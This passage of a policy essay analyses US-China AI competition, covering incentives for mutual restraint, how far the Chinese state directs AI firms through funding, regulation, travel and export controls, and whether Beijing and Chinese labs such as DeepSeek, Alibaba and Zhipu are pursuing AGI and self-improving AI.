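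Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty heavy enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. At a 5 percent risk, a lone racer gains 0.3 compared with joint restraint, so an even chance of being caught would deter it if the penalty were more than 0.6. If racing alone were worth 20, however, the gain would be 15.5, and the penalty would have to be more than 31. The approach therefore works well when the advantage from racing is modest but badly when it is decisive. It also depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden project.

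### Talks as a way to win concessions or time

China could offer safety promises in return for better chips, or prolong the talks while its companies catch up. Sheehan wants to rule out any such trade from the start. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, and he thinks a government that does it only as a favour to another will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he writes, Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander also want chips kept off the agenda, and they describe the talks as a regular exchange of technical methods with nothing to negotiate. Neither country would slow its AI development during such an exchange, so China would gain little by prolonging it.

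China could still learn something useful from discussions of how to test AI for dangerous abilities. Sheehan admits that knowing how to test for such an ability is sometimes close to knowing how to build it. If the details looked too risky to share, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

These replies are convincing, but they make the partnership much smaller. If each government does only what already suits it, neither has much to cheat on, but both are still racing. Better safety methods might cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, which would raise each country's expected payoff from −0.1 to 0.45. That is worthwhile but far below the 3 that each would get from joint restraint. The lower risk could also make a later pause harder to agree on, because joint restraint is stable at 10 percent and unstable at 5. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient and treats binding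 agreements as a bonus.

Others want to ask for more. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 talks to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. McGuire wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect. When one side will accept limits only because the other does, anyone who wants those limits has to negotiate, even if the negotiations exclude chips.

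Chinese officials have a similar suspicion about American motives. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the hard part now is persuading them that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back, rather than getting China to take the risks seriously. Amodei's September essay probably made that harder. ABC News reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

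The worked example assigns both countries a payoff of 3 for holding back, but a pause that kept China in second place might be worth only 2 to Beijing. Holding back would then be China's better choice only if it put the risk of disaster above 14 percent, twice the American threshold. Americans who want both a pause and a permanent lead are therefore making the pause harder to get.

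## How far the Chinese state directs the AI industry

The Chinese government would need power over AI companies to keep any promise to limit AI or to carry out any plan to win an AI race. Western writers disagree about how much it has. Some describe DeepSeek and Alibaba as arms of the Communist Party, while others say private firms lead and officials follow with money and slogans.

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) made the extent of state direction easier to test by separating how the state invests in AI companies, regulates them and buys from them. They read company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents, and did case studies of firms such as Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. They concluded that the government mostly works with private companies through bargaining and incentives, in ways that are "not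 necessarily autocratic".

They acknowledge that public documents don't show every channel of influence. A company's charter wouldn't record an official's phone call, for example. Their paper also came out in September 2025, before Beijing's travel restrictions on AI engineers at private companies became known and before it proposed export controls on AI models. The state also supplies computing power and data, and decides which people, money and technology may cross the border.

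### Where the investment comes from

Foreign investors funded much of the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Leia Wang describes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* how the state replaced them. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Private Chinese money also dried up after stricter financial rules in 2018 and a crackdown on technology companies in 2021. By 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds.

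The large platforms are the biggest spenders on Chinese AI, while venture capital mainly funds start-ups, so looking at venture capital alone exaggerates the state's role as a funder. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports a Renmin University estimate that the technology giants and the three big telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The operators are state-owned, so not all of this is private money, but Alibaba's three-year investment plan alone comes to nearly 130 billion yuan a year.

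The main national funds are small by comparison, except in chips.

| Fund | Year | Size (yuan) | What it invests in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", first phase | 2014 | 139 billion | Chips |
| "Big Fund", second phase | 2019 | About 200 billion | Chips |
| "Big Fund", third phase | 2024 | 344 billion | Chips and the tools to make them |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | Young AI companies, from computing and data to robots |
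| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion | Chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other priorities |

Beijing has put most of its own money into semiconductors, where American export controls hurt the industry, and has left the companies that make models to find much of their funding elsewhere. The three rounds of the Big Fund, which invests in semiconductors, total more than eleven times the national AI fund. Alibaba's planned spending for a single year is more than twice the AI fund.

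### How a guidance fund works

Government guidance funds are supposed to combine public money with private judgement. In the 100-billion-yuan fund, the economic planning agency and the finance ministry set up a national company that invests in three regional funds. Those funds invest in smaller ones, usually run by private venture capitalists, which buy shares in start-ups. Other investors are supposed to add money along the way, so that the fund draws about a trillion yuan into the industries Beijing favours.

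Provinces and cities have their own funds, which relied heavily on income from selling land. After the property market slumped, many local governments promised money they didn't have. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND Corporation study (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), cites research on 1,849 guidance funds. By 2021, only 26 percent had raised as much as they planned, and only about a third had made any investments.

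Officials in Beijing set the priorities for state investment but rarely pick the companies. Lower-level fund managers choose companies within those priorities, under pressure from local officials. These officials change posts every three to five years, according to Leia Wang, so they prefer projects that will produce visible results before their next review. They often require a company to put some of the investment back into the local economy. Local funds also generally have to invest within their own area, so money goes to the best company in the province even when there is a much better one in a neighboring province.

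Investors also protect themselves against failure. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable too.

Suppose a city's fund invests 100 million yuan in a start-up that promises to go public within five years or repay the money with 8 percent annual interest. If the company misses the date, it owes about 147 million yuan, probably when it is least able to pay. Some funds have gone after founders' personal property and had those who couldn't pay put on a national debtors' blacklist. DiPippo and colleagues say that such repayment clauses turn shares into disguised loans. These are a poor way to fund AI research, which may take many years to earn anything.

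Some failures have also involved corruption and waste. In 2022, investigators accused senior managers of the Big Fund of steering billions to favoured firms, and the chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin collapsed after receiving large sums from the state. But the record isn't uniformly bad, as the Big Fund reported a 125 percent return on its first phase between 2014 and 2019.

Beijing has tried to fix some of these problems. Guidelines from January 2025 tell officials not to judge a fund on one bad investment or one bad year, and can excuse managers from blame for losses if they did due diligence. This helps fund managers more than founders who have signed redemption clauses. Rules from January 2026 add national lists of what funds may and may not invest in, compulsory registration and yearly reviews, but it is not yet known whether they work.

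All this gives the state a lot of influence over which industries get money and where companies put their offices, but much less over what their engineers do. It also draws many companies into the same fields. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40 percent of the world's total, and more than 150 companies entered the market for humanoid robots within two years of a ministry calling the technology important. In 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power or electric cars, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" His complaint suggests that he doesn't have close control over the industry.

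Leia Wang thinks the waste is partly intended. When too many companies make the same thing, prices fall, customers adopt the technology and the survivors learn to sell abroad. About 400 of China's 500 electric-car ventures closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020, and BYD, one of the survivors, overtook Tesla in battery-electric cars. The price of using Chinese language models has already fallen by more than 90 percent. Her comparison explains how the state can get cheap AI without choosing a winner, but it is less helpful for frontier research, where one very well-funded laboratory may achieve more than a hundred poorly funded ones.

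### How much the state spends

Estimates of China's spending on industrial policy across all industries, not just AI, range from about 1.7 to 4 percent of GDP. The lower estimate, from CSIS for 2019, is deliberately cautious but still more than four times the study's figure for the United States, 0.39 percent. The higher estimate is from the International Monetary Fund for 2023.

The two figures differ more because of their methods than because of the years they cover. Both are estimates, because China doesn't publish a full account of its subsidies. The IMF uses a broader measure of support that isn't paid out directly, such as cheap loans and land. It also assumes that unlisted firms receive support at about the same rate as listed ones. DiPippo and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes the IMF's total too high. Neither estimate includes the value of rules that favour Chinese suppliers,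 which is very hard to measure.

Figures for guidance funds vary for similar reasons. Leia Wang gives 7.7 trillion yuan to the end of 2024, counting the registered capital of each fund. DiPippo and colleagues give more than 13 trillion in commitments by 2025, about half of it actually invested. A headline that reports the larger number as money spent on technology therefore overstates the spending about twofold, even if all the invested money went to technology.

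The trend in state support for companies is clearer than the total amount. DiPippo and colleagues collected the subsidies and taxes that 5,377 non-financial companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges reported in their accounts. They estimated tax breaks by comparing what each company paid with what it would have owed at the standard 25 percent rate, and took government procurement figures from the finance ministry.

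| Type of support | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies to listed firms | About 240 billion yuan (2022) | About 182 billion yuan (2025) |
| Tax breaks for listed firms | About 367 billion yuan (2022) | About 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government procurement | 4.1% of GDP (2016) | 2.5% of GDP (2024) |

Subsidies have fallen by about a quarter since 2022 and tax breaks by about a sixth. Industrial and information technology firms lost the most in direct subsidies in 2024. The main reason is that local governments are short of money. Procurement began to shrink relative to the economy in 2016.

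This is good evidence about Chinese industry in general but weaker evidence about AI. The companies in the sample produced roughly 9 percent of China's economic output in 2023. Because the sample covers only mainland exchanges, it leaves out Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are listed in Hong Kong or New York, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are not publicly traded. The procurement figure also excludes state-owned companies, which bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times as much as government bodies did.

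As cash has become scarce, Beijing has turned to investment and to mandates that cost it little. Government offices have to buy Chinese computers and software that meet a "secure and controllable" standard. Since 2025, Chinese-made goods have had a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. State-owned companies have to give newly invented Chinese equipment a fair chance, and the government subsidises insurance in case it breaks. DiPippo and colleagues think such mandates move the cost of industrial policy from the government's budget to the companies and public bodies that must follow them.

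Researchers can measure the fall in subsidies, but there is no total for mandates, so the claim that mandates have grown is based on counting and reading policies. The surge in bank lending to industry also seems to be ending, so not all forms of state finance are growing.

Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026), in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, reach a similar conclusion in more alarming language. They describe an "industrial policy of everything" and say that public buyers and state-owned companies now create large-scale demand for new technologies such as AI. They wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms. But they also report falling profits and weakening private investment, and they warn that a government that supports every industry may help none of them much.

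### Rules and the Party

AI companies influence the rules they must follow. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at the platforms helped shape China's early AI regulations, although the Party's worries about online content usually started the process. Cheng and Lim found a similar give-and-take in the provinces, where local governments mostly offer grants and tax breaks to companies that follow national priorities and seldom punish those that don't.

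The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this approach. It includes "trigger-based regulation", which Angela Zhang describes in the DigiChina collection as letting a new technology develop and stepping in quickly once a definite risk appears. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that the plan also promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. The government would not need to promise this if it already ran these companies.

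When officials do intervene, though, they can be harsh. In 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, after its founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, and then forced it to restructure. They fined Alibaba about 18 billion yuan the following year. The ride-hailing company DiDi had to leave the New York Stock Exchange soon after listing there, and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan.

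These cases show that no private company is too big for the Party to discipline. But the crackdown also helped to drive away private investors, whom the state then had to replace. Since 2023 Beijing has been trying to reassure business owners, and in April 2025 it passed a law promising private firms fair competition and equal market access. In August 2026 even the Cyberspace Administration, which licenses chatbots, published a five-year plan to help digital companies grow and compete abroad, though the plan also included pointed language about bad behaviour there, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

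The Party also has organisations inside companies. Under the 2018 version of China's company law, Party organisations "shall be established" in firms, and firms must provide what those organisations need. About half of private companies had such a unit by 2018, according to a survey that DiPippo and colleagues cite. This figure is very little evidence of what the units do, which probably varies a lot between companies.

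A more specific tool is the "golden share", a small stake with special rights attached. State bodies have bought golden shares of 1 or 2 percent in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the social network Weibo. The rights can include a seat on the board, a veto over some decisions and control over content licences. Cheng and Lim find that founders and their managers still run AI companies from day to day, and that the state usually holds only a minority of the shares. The state can still have a good deal of power over a company without managing it, because officials can block some decisions and fine the company.

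### Computing power, data and government customers

Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what firms may do with government data, and that many firms prefer public, synthetic or in-house data anyway. This weakens the popular theory that dictatorship is good for AI because the government can give companies huge amounts of data about its citizens, although some firms may not keep to their contracts. The theory makes much more sense for facial recognition, which can learn from police camera footage, than for chatbots, which learn mostly from text.

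The new five-year plan would give the state a larger role in supplying data. It provides for national collections of training data, specialised datasets for particular industries and a national market where companies can trade data. It would also give companies more access to scientific data from state-funded projects. Murphy points out that the plan leaves open who would decide which companies get that data, and how much.

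Computing power is a bigger undertaking. The government is building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to connect data centres across the country and send work to those with spare capacity. Triolo lists other tools in the plan:

- very large computing clusters at national hubs
- government purchases and leasing of computing services
- data centres close to renewable power
- cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms

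Banks are also part of the effort. When the plan came out in March 2026, some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent.

Beijing started a building boom with its earlier "Eastern Data, Western Computing" scheme, but it couldn't make local officials build where it wanted. Data centres were supposed to go to western provinces, where power is cheaper. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Many of the new centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have since dropped more than 100 projects.

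The network could get more out of the chips China already has, but it can't produce better ones. Schaefer, of Trivium China, calls making advanced chips an engineering problem and thinks the state can do little more to speed up the research. In the five-year plan, the state promises "extraordinary measures" for chips and other key technologies, but chipmaking already has plenty of money and urgency, and more of both won't necessarily solve the problem.

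The state also gains influence as a customer, but it isn't always an attractive one. In 2025, public bodies and state-owned companies reportedly owed suppliers 4.5 trillion yuan in overdue payments, so a start-up with enough private customers has a good reason to avoid government work.

### Who and what may leave the country

Limits on foreign travel are the strongest evidence that the state does more than follow private firms. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted trips abroad by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September the authorities extended the restrictions to some of their families, and the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chips now need permission even for a short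 trip.

The Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil (2026) notes in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* that China had long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies. By extending these limits to private firms, the state is treating engineers who work on chatbots somewhat like nuclear scientists.

Part of the policy is public. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that under rules that took effect on September 15, officials can stop anyone they consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security from leaving. The broad wording lets officials decide case by case, and an engineer can't easily know in advance whether a job offer abroad would count as a danger.

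The Chinese state also limits foreign capital. After Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, for $2 billion, Beijing forced it to undo the deal. The authorities have also moved to restrict American investment in companies that work on sensitive technology. American rules started the shortage of foreign capital, and Beijing has made it worse. Founders who hope to sell to an American company may now leave China early, before their business or staff become important enough for the authorities to stop them.

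On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on highly sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or vital information systems. Other items, including the design of some advanced AI chips, would need a licence.

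The draft would still allow ordinary business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models running on servers overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, so people abroad could keep using Chinese chatbots and building products on them. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt.

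That exemption matters less for new models, since a model isn't public until its developer releases it. On October 22 an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies' plans went ahead, so the process isn't a ban on open models, but it now gives officials an opportunity to refuse.

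Companies seem to have played a part in this too. The Trivium China Podcast discussed reports in July, three months before the draft appeared, that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. Officials were trying to reconcile the competitiveness of Chinese models with security, and they needed the companies' knowledge to do it. The controls therefore fit Cheng and Lim's picture of consultation, although the government consulting these companies can also stop an engineer at the airport.

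### DeepSeek and Unitree

Two Hangzhou companies show that state money and state control don't always go together. The robot maker Unitree started in 2016 and stayed fairly obscure for years. After the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, Unitree raised nearly a billion yuan from investors including the state-backed Shenzhen Capital Group and China Internet Investment Fund. Later backers included funds from Beijing and Shanghai, Tencent and Alibaba. Its robots danced on state television's New Year gala in 2025, and it has since applied to list in Shanghai at a valuation of 42 billion yuan.

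DeepSeek had much less obvious help from the state, and its founder still holds most of its Chinese operating company. Yet the state has treated it as a national asset. Its leading staff need permission to travel, and it went through registration for open release. Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The national AI fund also reportedly plans to invest in DeepSeek.

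A robot maker and a model developer differ in many ways, so this comparison proves little, but it suggests that officials pay attention to a company because it has become important, whether or not the state funded its growth. If so, a low state shareholding is poor evidence that a company is independent. DeepSeek's early history is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party planned China's success in AI, because DeepSeek is the country's best-known AI success and its founder funded it with his own money.

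### The comparison with Washington

The American government has also become more involved in the AI industry, though from a much lower starting point, by buying shares in companies, controlling chip exports and asking developers to submit powerful models before release. According to Chorzempa, both countries' AI plans present AI as vital to strategic competition and favour open models, but they differ most in the role of the state. The American plan concentrates on removing obstacles for companies, while the Chinese plan gives the government a large part in providing chips, computing power and data.

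China also supports research more heavily through its tax rules, which covered about 32 percent of the cost of research for a large, profitable company in 2023, compared with 3 percent in the United States. But for an AI company, the difference in how it can resist government demands is more important. An American company can take the government to court, complain to newspapers or support the other party at the next election, while a Chinese company can bargain before officials decide but has very few options afterwards.

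### What Beijing could enforce

The Chinese state can stop things much more reliably than it can make them happen. It can block a sale to a foreign company, delay the release of a model, stop an engineer from leaving the country and break up a business. It can also flood an industry with money within a couple of years. But it can't produce a scientific breakthrough or a better chip by decree, and it struggles to get local governments to spend money as the central government wants. Local planning offices still answer mainly to local leaders, whose promotion depends largely on economic growth.

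Private companies lead China's AI research and pay for much of it. Officials monitor their work and then decide how far they may go. Neither Western account of Chinese AI fits this arrangement very well. The claim that the Party runs the labs is wrong about daily work, but it is closer to the truth when a company's plans conflict with something Beijing considers vital.

The Chinese state's power to stop AI companies from doing things should make it easier to enforce an agreement to limit AI, since such an agreement would consist mostly of prohibitions. Suppose Beijing agreed that no company would train a model above a certain size without permission. Only a handful of Chinese developers could afford to break that rule. These developers need chips, electricity and large data centres, and their senior staff can't leave the country without approval. A company that defied a clear order from the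 central leadership would take a great risk for a model it might never be allowed to sell.

A rule that depended on thousands of local officials would be much weaker. If inspectors had to find every cluster of chips in the country, they would rely partly on mayors who had attracted the data centres and wanted to keep them. The 2021 crackdown also frightened investors for years, and Beijing would be reluctant to repeat it in an industry it counts on for growth. It would probably enforce a limit firmly only if its leaders believed in the danger themselves or wanted something valuable in return.

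The Chinese government's power over companies also doesn't guarantee that the government itself won't cheat. Officials who could close a private laboratory could also move its engineers and chips to a secret state project, and Chinese courts and newspapers probably wouldn't expose them. The United States might therefore have reason to trust Beijing to control DeepSeek and Alibaba but still want to check what Beijing itself was doing.

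## Whether China is trying to build superintelligence first

Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government seem to want somewhat different things from AI, so evidence about one's aims is poor evidence about the other's. Several founders say they are working towards AGI, and the head of Alibaba has called superintelligence the final goal. The government's main policies are mostly about getting people to use AI and set no target for superintelligence.

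### What the government has asked for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the document behind AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI. Its targets are for adoption. Smart devices, AI agents and similar products should reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

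These would be odd milestones for a government that expected AI to be building its own successors by 2030. But a practical-sounding policy doesn't rule out a race. The White House's AI Action Plan is also mostly about construction and exports, and American companies are racing anyway.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore" paths to general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The promise takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and has no date or measure of success. It can still influence officials. One commenter on the post noted that officials' chances of promotion usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, and local officials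 responded to the equally vague plan of 2017 with subsidies.

How much the promise means depends partly on whether 通用人工智能 is translated as "general-purpose AI" or as AGI. The first reading would add very little to AI Plus, while the second would mean the government has for the first time told the whole country to look for a way to build machines that rival people.

The milder translation was reasonable in 2017. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it has become harder to defend, because the next sentence of the 2026 plan separately mentions "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), and the drafters would have had little need for two names for the same thing. This makes AGI the likelier meaning, though the government may not picture AGI as Americans do. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo in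 April 2025, expects AGI to deal with objects and people in the real world and not just with data, which could describe a very capable robot.

Even on the stronger translation, exploring routes to AGI falls far short of trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. China's leaders can also make AI a top priority without racing to build superintelligence. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that they now care about AI far more than any other technology, but that Xi sees it as something that improves a huge number of industries.

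### The case that Beijing is already pushing for AGI

The best case for the opposite view is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which Johnson (2025) wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. He thinks the Party wants both AGI and widespread adoption of AI, and expects each to help the other, so it is a mistake to ask which one China wants. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research could give China an AGI that it controls and no foreign government can withhold.

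Johnson begins with the 2017 plan, which already listed theory for "general" AI as a research topic. In 2018 Xi told scientists to venture into the uncharted parts of AI. Local governments then turned the idea into programmes:

- In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General AI, which was to build agents with people's core mental abilities.
- In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training data, build platforms for testing AGI and explore "new paths" towards it.
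- That December, Inner Mongolia and Anhui hosted competitions in general AI. More than 300 teams entered the one in Anhui, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to the province.
- In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a software centre for AGI.
- In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on five branches of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

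The same month, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 came out, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In June the industry ministry ordered its units to coordinate general and industry-specific models, and AI Plus followed in August. Johnson concludes that the state already has the parts of a single project. It builds the computing centres, pays for research and sets the standards for testing, safety and ethics, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the breakthroughs on a large scale.

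The Five-Year Plan partly supports his view. Five months after he wrote, the plan repeated the wording of Beijing's 2023 measures almost unchanged, as one would expect if AGI were moving from local programmes into national policy. Those who share his view can also cite the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the pledge covers AI, although it also covers quantum technology and other fields.

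But Johnson often reads the word "general" as a reference to AGI when it probably isn't. The industry ministry was writing about 通用大模型, the general-purpose models that the Five-Year Plan lists separately. None of the passages he quotes from AI Plus contains the Chinese term for AGI, and he describes the capabilities in it as "AGI-adjacent". Xi's phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, has no word for "decisive", and Johnson himself translates it elsewhere as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". He also treats a remark by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party believes, but it is weak evidence of that.

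The competitions and local centres are real, but Chinese provinces do much the same for any technology that Beijing favours, and the 300 teams in Anhui had no realistic chance of training a frontier model. Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state have taken AGI seriously as a field of research since at least 2020, but not that the leadership thinks the first country to reach it will dominate the rest.

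### Whether the state is gathering computing power

Sceptics consider whether the Chinese government is pooling advanced chips a more practical test than what its documents say. The largest models need tens of thousands of these chips working together, and China is short of them. A government determined to be first would therefore have to pool them, probably by taking them from companies using them for something else.

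There is no public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that too many Chinese companies were building basic models and that the country's resources were scattered and partly wasted. According to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, he said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-class chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

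The Chinese government is building a national computing network that should, among other things, give small firms cheaper access to computing power. If it were running a crash programme, the country's best-known AI developer would be an obvious place to send more of that power. The very large clusters planned for national hubs could serve such a programme one day, but nobody has reported that the state is reserving them for one developer.

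The test isn't perfect. American companies are racing without any central project, and China could in principle do the same, although its chip shortage makes that harder. Computing power could also become concentrated for purely commercial reasons. Liang expects the market to shrink to perhaps two large companies and two small ones, which could look from abroad like the start of a state programme.

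### What company leaders say they want

Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He thinks AI can't keep improving itself on stored data alone, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. Once AI works in the physical world, he argues, it can gather new data, improve its own training and eventually redesign itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict enormous demand for it. Still, he was talking this way almost a year before most of his competitors.

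Liang's views are known mainly from a leaked transcript of the May meeting, which lasted nearly four hours. DeepSeek didn't confirm that it was genuine, as Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported, but 李 and 温 had it verified by an institution that took part in the investment. Liang said DeepSeek worked only on the main route to AGI and treated its products as by-products. He described the route as a staircase:

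1. Models that reason step by step, which was the work of 2025.
2. Agents, the work of 2026.
3. Continual learning, so that a model keeps learning after its training.
4. A "singularity", at which the model can do everything people can, including developing its own next version.
5. Robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

The fourth step is recursive self-improvement under another name. In remarks collected by the Chinese news account elsewhere别处发生 (2026), Liang calls the singularity "gradual" and says DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own developers because that is the fastest way to AGI.

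Zhipu is the most explicit about how it plans to build AGI. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told staff that for two years the company would put AGI ahead of quick income from applications. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) describes four priorities: long tasks, teams of agents that run themselves, "fully self-training" models, and safety.

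In full self-training, AI would take over the work of the engineers who now train it. It would write the code, produce and clean the data, start the training run and use the results to design the next experiment. One technique is self-play, in which a model sets problems and answers them while another model checks and grades the answers. This already works fairly well in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check. It may use more computing power than ordinary training, but it needs fewer people. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

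Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sounds less excited. He has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reports that he expects new opportunities to keep appearing. These remarks suggest he doesn't expect the first self-improving AI to leave everyone else behind. But he was answering people who thought Tencent had fallen behind, so he had a reason to say this.

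Some of this talk is surely aimed at investors. Tang wrote two days after Zhipu announced a large share sale. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in the week MiniMax's shares collapsed, its founder, Yan Junjie, promised to take no salary until the company achieved AGI.

The developers' actions are harder to dismiss. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regarded as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Qian notes that neither called this recursive self-improvement. She thinks Western analysts who search Chinese speeches for the phrase will miss much of the work, because developers benefit from automating their own programming whatever they believe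 about AGI.

By September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies had published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself without people, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies believed in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most people thought. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers, who can let American companies solve the hard safety problems first and then use the answers.

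### What they can spend

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing, includes a dispute over whether investors are putting serious money into AGI. Investors did in the summer of 2026, at least by Chinese standards.

| Company | Raised in June or July 2026 | In US dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 50 billion yuan | 7.4 billion |
| Zhipu | HK$31.4 billion | 4 billion |
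| MiniMax | HK$16 billion | 2 billion |

About 20 billion yuan of DeepSeek's total came from Liang. The other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the national AI fund, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*.

Together the three companies raised about $13 billion. At about the same time, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of nearly $47 billion a year. Revenue isn't investment, but a company can spend it on chips, and these Chinese start-ups have very little revenue. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, and some of that has to serve its cloud customers. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't train a model the size of the largest ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan, and that it was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power.

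Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because a company may simply lack resources. Liang told investors that DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it could afford, and would build bigger ones if it had the chips. The Chinese government does have the money, but it has put far more into its chip funds than into the national AI fund. That split would be strange if Xi believed the first superintelligence would determine the balance of power this century, unless he thought chips had to come first.

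### Scientists who doubt that language models are enough

Many senior Chinese scientists think AGI needs more than bigger language models. Zhu Songchun, of the Beijing Institute for General AI, is the best known of them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began work on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects language models that interact with people to be followed by agents that interact with the virtual world, and then by machines with bodies that interact with the physical one. He argues that intelligence appears only when a machine can perceive the world, act on it and learn from what happens. The Beijing Academy of AI expects progress to come from "world models", which predict what will happen next in a scene instead of the next word in a text. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, considers robots crucial but expects large models to be the foundation.

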